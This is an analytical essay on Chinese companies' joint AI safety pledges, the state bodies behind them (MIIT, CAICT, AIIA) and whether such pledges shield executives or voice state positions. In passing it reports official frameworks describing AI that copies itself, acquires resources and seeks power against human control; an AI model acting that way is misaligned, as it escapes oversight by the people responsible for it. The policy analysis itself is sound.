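# Joint AI safety pledges by Chinese companies and what they let executives leave unsaid

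## The two pledges and the bodies behind them

Since 2024, Chinese AI companies have signed two sets of voluntary promises about AI safety. In May 2024, Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, which now also goes by Z.ai, is a Beijing start-up that builds large language models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the December 2024 Commitments), a set of six promises released by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The AIIA is an industry consortium that works under the guidance of a government ministry.

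Neither pledge is legally binding. Both deal, to differing degrees, with severe risk. The term mainly covers misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a system acts in ways that its developers and users can no longer direct or stop. Each company signs the same wording as its competitors, so no founder or chief executive has to say anything about catastrophe personally.

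### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit was the second in a series of international AI meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. On its opening day, 21 May 2024, the UK government named 16 signatories to the safety commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) consists of eight numbered promises. Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's plan for assessing severe risks, setting thresholds for them and acting when a model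 reaches one.

Zhipu, a start-up, was the only Chinese company among the 16 signatories, which the UK government presented as representing both of the world's leading AI powers. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) ranked it third by market share among suppliers of language models to Chinese businesses. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent did not sign. According to Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the people who drew up the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not take the companies' absence as proof that they lacked interest. He gives no other reason for it, though a company's reasons for staying out of a foreign pledge in May and joining a domestic one in December would reveal a good deal about what it wants from a joint pledge.

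Besides having his company on the list, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, made a statement in his own name. The UK government published it alongside statements from executives at Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Zhang wrote about the responsibility to ensure safety as companies approach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and about aligning such systems with human values. His statement was mild, and he named no particular danger.

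### Beijing, December 2024

The December 2024 Commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier risks. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) that lists the signatories by their legal names. Some names are hard to recognise because they are translated literally. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI and "Xiyu" is MiniMax.

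The 17 signatories, listed here by their familiar names, fall into four rough groups. Six are large technology companies or parts of them: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance. Four are start-ups that build language models: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Five are older AI and software companies: 360 Security, 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime. The other two belong to state telecom operators. China Mobile signed as a group, and China Telecom signed through its AI subsidiary. The promises of these two were already hard to separate from the state's.

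The list covers most of the major Chinese developers, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) observed. Two prominent language-model start-ups, Moonshot AI and Baichuan, are missing. The heading refers to the "first" companies to sign, so the AIIA evidently expected more. Zhipu was the only company that had signed both pledges by the end of 2024, so only its case allows a direct comparison of the two.

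Accounts differ on who announced the December text. Singer credits the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank, while Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, credits the AIIA. The disagreement matters little because CAICT runs the AIIA.

### MIIT, CAICT and the AIIA

CAICT is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), a department of China's central government. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view of current issues, and they contribute to policy and legislation. CAICT leads the AIIA and provides its secretariat. A CAICT notice of July 2025, which Secrss (2025) reposted, lists Yu Xiaohui as both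 president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA.

The alliance was a state project from the start. Luong and Arnold (2021) recount in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* that a group of institutions set it up in October 2017, led by four state bodies: MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its purpose was to help carry out that year's national AI plan. The AIIA describes itself as market-driven and dominated by companies, and companies did make up 511 of the 567 members Luong and Arnold found on its list in March 2020. In the top tier, however, state-owned enterprises, including China Mobile, made up nearly half of the companies among the vice-chairs. State enterprises and government members together made up 19 percent of the middle tier and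 9 percent of the ordinary members.

Those figures are old and predate several of the companies that signed in 2024. Newer evidence about the leadership points the same way. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of MIIT who chairs the alliance's strategic committee, attended the AIIA's plenary in Beijing on 3 February 2026, along with Yu and a serving MIIT official, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026) reports that another MIIT official gave a keynote at the next plenary, in Wuhan on 9 April, and set out the ministry's five priorities for the industry.

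Companies have practical reasons to stay on good terms with these bodies. Luong and Arnold describe AIIA competitions whose winners receive subsidies and state-backed investment. The 2018 medical AI winner, iDeepWise, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million in research subsidies over three years and 20 million in investment from a state-backed fund. CAICT also tests models, and by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 from more than 30 organisations. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax among the developers, and all four signed the pledge that December. Experts consulted for the survey thought commercial motives mattered here, since a company can show customers a good score. So at least some signatories had dealings with CAICT before it offered them a pledge, and they may have signed to keep those dealings friendly, without considering severe risk or an executive's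 exposure.

None of this proves that MIIT ordered anyone to sign. The CAC, not MIIT, also runs the main regulatory check on entry to the Chinese market. Rules from July 2023 require developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the government, and Concordia AI counted 302 registrations by the end of 2024. The process includes a safety assessment against a bank of test questions, and the regulator gets access to the model before release. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* expects that the CAC would probably make any decision to block a model on safety grounds. The CAC helped found the AIIA, but the December pledge came from MIIT's branch of the state.

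### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the December pledge is 人工智能安全承诺. The word after 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") is *anquan* (安全), which translators must translate into English as "safety", "security" or both. Official translators have varied. The July 2025 revision of the AIIA's text kept *anquan* in the Chinese title, but the English title changed from "Safety" to "Security and Safety". In the body, a Chinese phrase that uses *anquan* once becomes "high-level security and safety measures" in English.

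In China, *anquan* also often refers to what a chatbot tells people about their government, which "safety" seldom does in English-speaking AI circles. A technical standard for testing the *anquan* of generative AI covers political control over what a model produces, as well as bias and privacy violations. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who says that when the Communist Party called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it historically meant mostly national security and the state's own control over the technology, rather than the technical safety of the systems.

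The sponsors of the December pledge built their own test, which is the best guide to what they mean by "safety". The AI Safety Benchmark, written by CAICT and an AIIA committee, is a set of 400,000 questions in Chinese. As of August 2024 it had three categories: social ethics, leaks of personal and corporate information, and "bottom lines and red lines", which consists of politically sensitive content and illegal content. Loss of control is a small part of the ethics category, where testers check whether a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-human inclinations". It is unclear what a bad score on those items would establish, since a model can produce hostile sentences without being able or disposed to act on them.

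A company might therefore keep a promise to test models for *anquan* largely by filtering political speech and protecting data. The word alone is not evidence that the signatories had catastrophe in mind, so any such evidence has to come from the surrounding text.

### The question

A company whose executives avoid addressing severe risk in their own names might still do so through a joint text, for at least three possible reasons. The text may protect the executives, who can point to a document that everybody signed. It may be the state's text, with the companies only adding their signatures. Or it may be intended for readers abroad.

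The two pledges do not bear equally on this. Foreign governments organised the Seoul Commitments, and only the December 2024 Commitments came about under a Chinese state-linked body. A theory about the shelter that a Chinese industry association gives to Chinese executives can draw on the December text alone. In Seoul, Zhipu had 15 other companies beside it but no Chinese peer, and if the authorities at home had disliked the pledge, it would have had no domestic company to share the blame. (The Seoul text does give a company's home government a role, as one of the parties to consult on risk thresholds.)

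Some executives do speak publicly about AI risk. In June 2024, four heads of Chinese start-ups discussed AI safety at the conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. Concordia AI reports that Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and that Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. Zhipu's head, Zhang Peng, pointed to his company's part in the Seoul Commitments, and the head of ModelBest spoke about models in robots and other devices. Of the four companies, only Zhipu was among the 17 that signed in December. The bluntest remarks came from executives whose companies did not sign, though with so few cases this may be chance.

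Zhang is the clearest exception. He personally signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight developers and found no other chief executive who had signed. Some staff but no leaders had signed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nobody had signed at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Leaders' reluctance to sign this statement was therefore not limited to China, and an explanation based only on Chinese politics would also have to account for the American leaders.

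### Timeline, May 2024 to November 2026

- 21 May 2024: Britain and South Korea announce the Seoul Commitments, with Zhipu as the one Chinese signatory.
- June 2024: The heads of Baichuan, Moonshot, Zhipu and ModelBest discuss AI safety in Beijing.
- July 2024: The Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national priorities, calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.
- December 2024: The AIIA releases the December 2024 Commitments with 17 signatories.
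- 7 February 2025: Britain adds MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and Magic to the Seoul list, as MLex (2025) reported.
- February 2025: The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, launches in Paris, an event that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes.
- 26 July 2025: CAICT and partner institutions release the seven-point July 2025 Framework in Shanghai.
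- October 2025: The superintelligence statement appears; Zhang Peng becomes a signatory.
- December 2025: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks, none of them Chinese.
- July 2026: Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 others sign a China Internet Association pact on AI agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).
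- 17 July 2026: Xi Jinping tells the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control, as Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*.
- 4 November 2026: CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others, 20 bodies in all, issue a self-discipline pact on AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

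## The case that a joint pledge protects the people who run the company

If a joint pledge protects executives, it does so by making a warning cheaper. An executive who warns of catastrophe alone may pay for it, and should pay less when the company signs the same words as its competitors. The argument has five premises:

1. A Chinese executive who personally warns of catastrophe can lose official favour.
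2. A joint pledge attributes the words to companies, not to persons.
3. The body that sponsors the pledge has accepted the wording.
4. Many companies sign at once, so none of them stands out.
5. An executive can afterwards cite the pledge instead of giving an opinion.

If all five hold, a company can put severe risk on record while its founder stays quiet.

No analyst of Chinese AI governance seems to have published the whole argument that a joint pledge shelters executives. Its parts come from authors who had other purposes and do not draw that conclusion. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, describes what executives have to fear. Singer explains why the backing of a state institute matters. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) treats the December 2024 Commitments as a collective industry position, and Concordia's review of 2024 includes a case of a chief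 executive pointing to a pledge. The list of signatories shows that companies sign, not individuals.

The nearest published parallel is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a group of internationally connected policy entrepreneurs created it so that China had a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit the political context at home. Like a joint pledge, it is an approved channel for a delicate subject. But its founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, which have no commercial founders to protect.

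### What a warning might cost

Wang argues that Chinese founders have learned to leave the largest questions about AI to the state because they have repeatedly seen what happens to entrepreneurs who appear too independent. Her examples include Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who vanished from public view after criticising financial regulators, and, most recently, the AI company Manus, whose executives the authorities barred from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta. Officials are also hostile to warnings about AI itself, at least when Americans give them. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that a foreign ministry spokesman deplored "fearmongering" after Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026.

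None of this shows a Chinese executive losing favour for a warning about AI. Ma's offence concerned finance, and the trouble at Manus concerned a foreign buyer. The closest case in Wang's article is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway and later warned about a proposed national system of online identification. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. But Lao was criticising the state's own use of technology, not warning that a company's model might escape control. Wang herself accepts that worries about job losses and scams can circulate, especially when presented as a matter of responsible governance. The blunt remarks that two start-up heads made in June 2024 are also evidence against a firm prohibition.

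A looser version of the premise is more plausible, and it is enough for the argument. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, suggests that savvy people in China avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled on a view. The essay is about scientists, two of whom head state-backed laboratories, and a founder with shareholders and a regulator to satisfy may feel less free. Still, it suggests that executives mostly face uncertainty. A remark that is harmless this year may conflict with next year's guideline, and the executive cannot take it back.

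Besides fear, a lack of concern or a commercial motive could explain why executives avoid talking about catastrophe. Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He also reports that developers already find the existing rules burdensome (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Executives who don't worry about catastrophe don't need protection from the consequences of mentioning it. If they find the rules burdensome, they also have a commercial reason to avoid the subject, because a public warning invites more rules.

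An outsider can't tell whether an executive stays silent about AI risk out of fear or indifference. Some Chinese businesspeople do talk about it, but dismissively. Ray Von, head of the Tencent-backed start-up OpenPie, told the American broadcaster CNBC that the public debate about AI risk was exaggerated, according to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*. He may well mean it, but his view matched the foreign ministry's line that month, so it was safe to express. His comment is therefore weak evidence of what an executive with the opposite view would have dared to tell a reporter.

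### How signing together would help

No founder, chief executive or chief scientist appears on the December pledge's list of signatories. The preamble uses "we", and the six promises are instructions with no grammatical subject, so a reporter cannot quote any sentence as one executive's opinion. DeepSeek signed, although its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely grants interviews. By contrast, six executives signed the White House accord of September 2026 in person, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

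A corporate signature gives executives limited protection. Everybody in the industry knows who runs Baidu, and an official who disliked the pledge could easily find the person to blame. But signing as a company spares executives from making a personal statement that a newspaper could print under their photograph.

The sponsor's acceptance of the wording probably protects executives more. Singer thinks that what he calls MIIT's implicit backing gives the promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. He also says China tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's vocabulary, before joining the international one. Three years ago, for instance, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first summit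 in Britain. In his account, an idea with traceable Chinese roots keeps its legitimacy longer. Singer uses the pattern to explain why Chinese and Western companies were converging, but it would also help a nervous executive. If that executive repeated a line from the December text, a critic would struggle to call it imported alarm, because the wording is Chinese and a ministry's own institute released it.

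MIIT's backing does not bind the CAC, however, and the CAC controls entry to the market. The signatories had some insight into the CAC's views, since ten of the 17 contributed to standards on generative AI that it released in March 2025, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Those standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024. The companies could therefore judge fairly well which words would cause trouble with the regulator, and had some reason to think the pledge's words would not.

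Signing together also keeps any one company from being singled out. Concordia AI called the commitments the "strongest collective position yet" on AI safety by Chinese industry. If a single company announced that its AI agents might contain "uncontrollable elements", a phrase from the December text, customers could take this as an admission about its product, and a rival's sales staff could repeat it to them. When Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent all sign a text containing the phrase, none of them gains an advantage from it. Chinese companies still make joint pledges, most recently the November 2026 pact on AI agents, which CAICT again led, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

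Companies that speak together without an official host can make things worse for themselves. When Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, Musk endorsed it within hours and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take similar steps. Chinese newspapers found the agreement itself suspicious. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as CNA reported, and Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) claimed that the real motive was to keep a hold on the market. Chinese state media might be kinder to Chinese companies, since American companies that want a slower race are an obvious target. But competitors who issue the same warning together can easily look like a cartel, and an official host is a good defence against that charge.

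Wide participation also makes a signature weak evidence that a company is concerned about severe risk. Once most of the industry has signed, companies draw attention by not signing, so a firm with no interest in severe risk would sign as readily as a worried one.

The idea that executives can use the pledge as a ready answer has the least support. Zhipu's Zhang Peng did something like it in June 2024, but the only pledge he could cite was the Seoul one, which had no Chinese sponsor. A better test came in September 2026, when CNBC asked Z.ai (Zhipu), Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent about the American warnings. All five declined to comment, wallstreet-online reported. Four of them had signed the December pledge and could have pointed to it, but evidently found it easier to say nothing. This was one request from one broadcaster, and it concerned other people's remarks rather than the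 companies' own practices. Even so, executives have little need of a prepared answer if they can decline to comment without consequence.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak version of the claim is that a joint pledge makes it less risky for executives personally to say what is already allowed, and the strong version is that it lets companies say what no executive could. Which version is more plausible depends largely on how much executives were already allowed to say, and by December 2024 that was a good deal.

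In September 2024 a standards committee issued an AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance. According to CNA, the framework described a possible future in which AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The September 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Xi Jinping raised the subject himself in a July 2026 speech. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that this was the first time he was known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment in the sense foreign safety researchers use.

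The dangers of AI remained open to discussion even after the foreign ministry complained about fearmongering. A day after making that complaint, spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The ministry apparently objected to the Americans who had raised the alarm and to what they stood to gain.

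The weak claim fits these facts reasonably well. Severe risk was a permitted topic in 2024, but an executive could not be sure who might raise it or how strongly. A text that a state-guided body had already released would remove some of that doubt. If so, the pledge protected executives most in 2024 and has protected them less since. After July 2026, an executive who wants protection for a remark about loss of control can quote Xi, which is safer than citing any industry pledge.

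The strong claim's own premises weaken it. The pledge protects executives because the sponsor has accepted the wording, and a body under a ministry's guidance is very unlikely to accept wording that the authorities forbid. Somebody was therefore free to say whatever reached the final text.

The claim holds only if the rule is about who is speaking. The authorities may accept a statement from an officially guided industry meeting that they would resent from a founder on a stage. Wang quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang, who describes AI in China as the state's instrument and adds that "the instrument does not get to interpret itself". On this view, a founder who announced that AI might end humanity would offend by presuming to explain what the technology means, whether or not the warning had merit. A company that promises to run tests and appoint a safety team offers no such explanation.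 But the more a pledge is limited to promises like these, the more of it an executive could have told an interviewer anyway.

Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project analysis, would reject the strong claim for another reason. He reads the pledge's safety language as part of a Party-led initiative that puts political security first, and he argues that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies. If he is right, the companies used the joint text to repeat official concerns and added none of their own. His evidence is indirect. It consists largely of the CAC's standards, and a company that helps draft a regulator's standard may mean something else by a pledge to a different body. But the strong claim needs at least one sentence in the December text that the authorities would have disliked, and nobody has yet pointed to one.

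### The designated leader

The best objection to this argument is that the pledge itself makes an individual at each company answerable for safety. In the first of its six promises, each company undertakes to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security. Under a later promise, companies must also assign accountability clearly in their plans for security incidents. According to Concordia AI, the state institute CAICT then asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the promises, including how they had organised their safety teams. The institute may therefore know who the responsible leader at each company is.

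The reply is that the pledge does not publicly name the designated leader, and a company can keep it without publishing the name or choosing its chief executive. The leader's job is to see that the company assesses risks and carries out safety measures. It doesn't require them to tell the public whether AI might cause a catastrophe, so the chief executive can still avoid the question. If something goes wrong, the appointment may even help the chief executive by providing a subordinate to blame.

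The argument therefore holds for executives' speech but not for their conduct. Journalists and customers see only a company's name, but officials can ask the company for any name the public text leaves out, and they can also take away official favour. So an executive may risk less by letting the company sign than by speaking, while whoever holds the safety post risks more when a model fails. The pledge could leave a founder worse off if they hold that post themselves, as the head of a small start-up might.

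### What the argument predicts

Three predictions follow, and later evidence can test each of them.

- The texts name risks that executives avoid. Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse should appear more plainly in the pledges than in what the signatories' executives say under their own names. If executives are the plainer speakers, they did not need the shelter. If both are vague, Graylin's explanation gains ground, because indifference would produce exactly that.
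- Signatories' executives cite the pledges. When somebody asks them about severe risk, they should mention what their company has signed. A refusal to comment counts against the prediction, and so does an answer that relies on Xi or on government rules.
- The texts go further than official documents do. A fair comparison uses only what officials had published by the time each text appeared. For the December 2024 Commitments and the July 2025 Framework, that means above all the framework of September 2024. The November 2026 pact on agents faces a higher bar, because by then officials had listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents, Xi had given his speech and the authorities had released a third version of the framework. The weak claim can survive if this prediction fails, since it concerns only what was already allowed. The strong claim cannot.

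## The case that the Chinese pledge speaks for the state

The argument about shelter rests on the assumption that the companies chose to say what is in the December 2024 Commitments. On a rival reading, the Commitments are a statement by the state that the companies signed. State-linked bodies launched the pledge, published it and followed up on it, and Chinese companies have signed similar documents for years. On this view, the pledge cannot shelter executives' opinions because those opinions played no part in it.

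A taxpayer who signs a government form makes a promise the tax office can enforce, but the form's wording isn't evidence of what the taxpayer believes. If the December text resembles that form, a phrase such as "uncontrollable elements" is evidence of what the officials and researchers who chose it think, and the 17 signatures show only that the companies didn't mind being listed.

The pledge could speak for the state even if nobody forced the companies to sign. It would be enough that a state-linked body supplied the words and the companies had little reason to refuse them. CAICT comes close to conceding this in its introduction to CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which revised the December pledge. It wrote that foreign colleagues at the Shanghai conference had praised China for actively promoting voluntary safety commitments among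 leading AI companies. If CAICT had seen the pledge as the companies' own idea, it would probably have given them the credit.

### Who wrote the December text

The China AI Industry Alliance's text lists 17 companies and names no drafter. Neither Singer nor Colville, whose article for the China Media Project criticises Singer's, identifies who wrote the pledge or cites an account of the drafting, though one may have been published. Their articles leave open whether CAICT had a finished text before it approached the companies, whether any company got a sentence changed, and whether MIIT or the CAC approved the result.

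CAICT is still the most likely author. In March 2024 it began working with Concordia AI, through the AIIA's safety committee, to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists topics including model evaluations, red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), security for model weights, research on risks, and plans like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie a developer's conduct to risk thresholds. Testing, red-teaming, security and risk research all reappear in the December text, so CAICT had much of the material nine months earlier.

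CAICT also often leads such work. In July 2024 it announced that one of its centres would lead the drafting of a compliance guide for large models, and it invited other organisations to take part. If the pledge came about in the same way, the companies commented on a text that CAICT had begun.

Some passages may still show the companies' influence. Singer points to a line on safety measures for open-source releases, an area where products such as DeepSeek's compete well. The pledge also lets each company define its own "realistic" risk baselines. The companies would have welcomed both provisions, but so would a ministry that wants the industry to grow. Singer suggests that the pledge lacks firm red lines because the government wanted to be seen embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies in the Covid years. Some of the wording probably came from neither side, since Singer finds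 language identical to the Seoul text's in places and thinks that text directly inspired the Chinese one.

However, a state body's authorship of a pledge is weak evidence that the companies signing it speak for the state. Two governments announced the Seoul Commitments, and hardly anyone reads OpenAI's signature as a statement by the British state. Whether a company could refuse matters more. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent stayed out of the Seoul pledge without obvious harm, but CAICT, an institute under a Chinese ministry, may be harder for them to turn down. Moonshot and Baichuan are missing from the December list. If they refused and suffered nothing for it, the 17 companies that signed had a real choice, but CAICT may not have asked them yet.

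### Self-discipline pacts, 2019 to 2026

The December text is a self-discipline pact (自律公约), an established type of voluntary code that Chinese companies adopt jointly, usually under a state-linked association. The AIIA released a draft of an earlier pact, which it called a joint pledge, on 31 May 2019 and took comments from its members and the public until 30 June. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version with a short introduction, describes the AIIA as apparently "pseudo-official".

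Most of the draft's 18 articles state general principles, such as fairness and privacy. The last few deal with the pledge itself. Signatories promise to obey the law and "relevant state provisions", and the AIIA takes responsibility for "formulating, revising, and interpreting" the pledge. A company that signed on those terms would be making a promise that the alliance could later reword and whose meaning the alliance would decide. The terms come from a draft, and New America could not tell whether every member would sign the final version. But it is hard to imagine a company accepting them for a statement of its own views.

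The 2019 draft also mentions loss of control. Under Article 5, humans should be able to supervise an AI system and take it over promptly, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control". The drafters probably had unreliable machines in mind more than a model with aims of its own, but the December pledge's reference to "uncontrollable elements" still had a precedent in the same alliance's documents from five years earlier.

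Singer argues that the AIIA's involvement in a subject has tended to foreshadow regulation. He writes that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials created the joint pledge and made recommendations that became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The dates are consistent with his account. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a news or video app, in August 2021. Those rules took effect in March 2022 and the deepfake rules in January 2023, and MIIT co-signed both. If a pledge is an early version of a regulation, then companies are trying out the state's wording before the state enacts it, which considerably strengthens the case that the pledge speaks for the state.

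The link looks weaker in the texts. The 2019 draft mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor synthetic media. It shares some broad principles with the later rules. For instance, it calls for explainable systems, and the 2022 rules entitle users to an explanation when an algorithm has a major impact on their rights. But it contains nothing like the requirement that platforms be able to intervene manually in trending topics to make them conform to "mainstream value orientations". Singer may have the working groups' separate recommendations in mind more than the pledge. Sheehan traces the rules to a fashion for face-swap videos and to the Party's alarm at the news app Toutiao, which threatened its power to choose which stories reached readers.

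Sheehan's history also makes it harder to treat the state as a single author. He denies that Party leaders dictated these rules, and he gives much of the credit to mid-level bureaucrats, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies. The companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". So a phrase in an official Chinese document may have started in a company's policy department. Sheehan was writing about regulations, but companies probably find pledges at least as easy to influence, since pledges are less formal.

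More recent pacts concern AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks using other tools. The China Internet Association, a different body from the AIIA, issued the July 2026 pact on agents and personal data. TechNode reported that the association also released a separate pact on mini-programs, the small apps that run inside a larger one, with Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu among the signatories. Executives don't need the cover of a joint pledge to support data protection. Chinese companies evidently sign such documents routinely, so their signing in December 2024 can be explained without assuming that their executives were nervous.

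CAICT and its partners released the November 2026 pact at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews lists eight measures:

- systems for verifying agents and establishing trust in them
- shared infrastructure to connect agents
- common standards, so that different developers' agents work together
- stronger defences against vulnerabilities and malicious use
- better internal oversight
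- protection of users' data and consumer rights
- faster adoption in manufacturing and commerce
- wider access to the technology

About half of these have to do with safety. The rest is industrial policy, and some of it isn't obviously in the interest of the companies that signed. A company with a leading agent has little reason to volunteer to make it work with a rival's, but a ministry that wants agents used throughout the economy has good reason to ask. CAICT had taken a similar line in January, in the foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance. It cited a State Council plan to spread AI through society, said the industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action on safety, and offered one. A pact is a convenient way for the institute to attach companies' names to such a framework.

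### A framework without company signatures

The July 2025 Framework is the best evidence that the pledge speaks for the state. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release in Shanghai alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute for the electronics and information industry. CAICT's account lists no company among those who released the text, though the list ends with the Chinese for "and others". The occasion was official too. CnAISDA hosted the session, and Shanghai's executive vice-mayor and the head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission spoke.

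In the December preamble, "we" referred to the 17 companies listed at the end. In the July version, "members of" CnAISDA launch the commitments, the preamble describes CAICT as leading the initiative, and no list of companies follows. But many of the promises make sense only for a company. The first, in its English version, calls for specialised teams "within the enterprise", which a university could not promise on behalf of a company such as Alibaba.

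CAICT does refer to "signatory companies" and plans to work with them to carry out the framework through disclosure, testing and verification. It may mean the companies that signed in December, assuming their consent carried over. Its account leaves open whether DeepSeek or any other particular company took part in the 2025 round. If consent did carry over, the companies are now committed to promises on frontier misuse and international cooperation that were not in the text they signed. The alliance's 2019 draft included a power to revise, which would have allowed such additions.

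Some of these state-linked authors do care about catastrophe. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent Chinese voice on severe AI risks, including loss of control. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, treat CnAISDA as the creation of a group of experts, and their title credits the thinkers, not the Party. The July text may therefore express the convictions of a few well-placed researchers. Companies still would not have written it, but it would be a mistake to read it only for the Party leadership's priorities.

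### Colville's argument from the standards

Besides sponsorship, Colville's China Media Project article considers what the signatories mean by safety. He concludes that the CAC-backed standards, to which ten of the 17 contributed, are probably a fair guide to the pledge's language. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". They describe red-teaming, a term the pledge also uses, as asking a model questions to check that its answers are safe, and they call for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 such questions and update it every month. A public model has to meet these standards to pass the CAC's registration.

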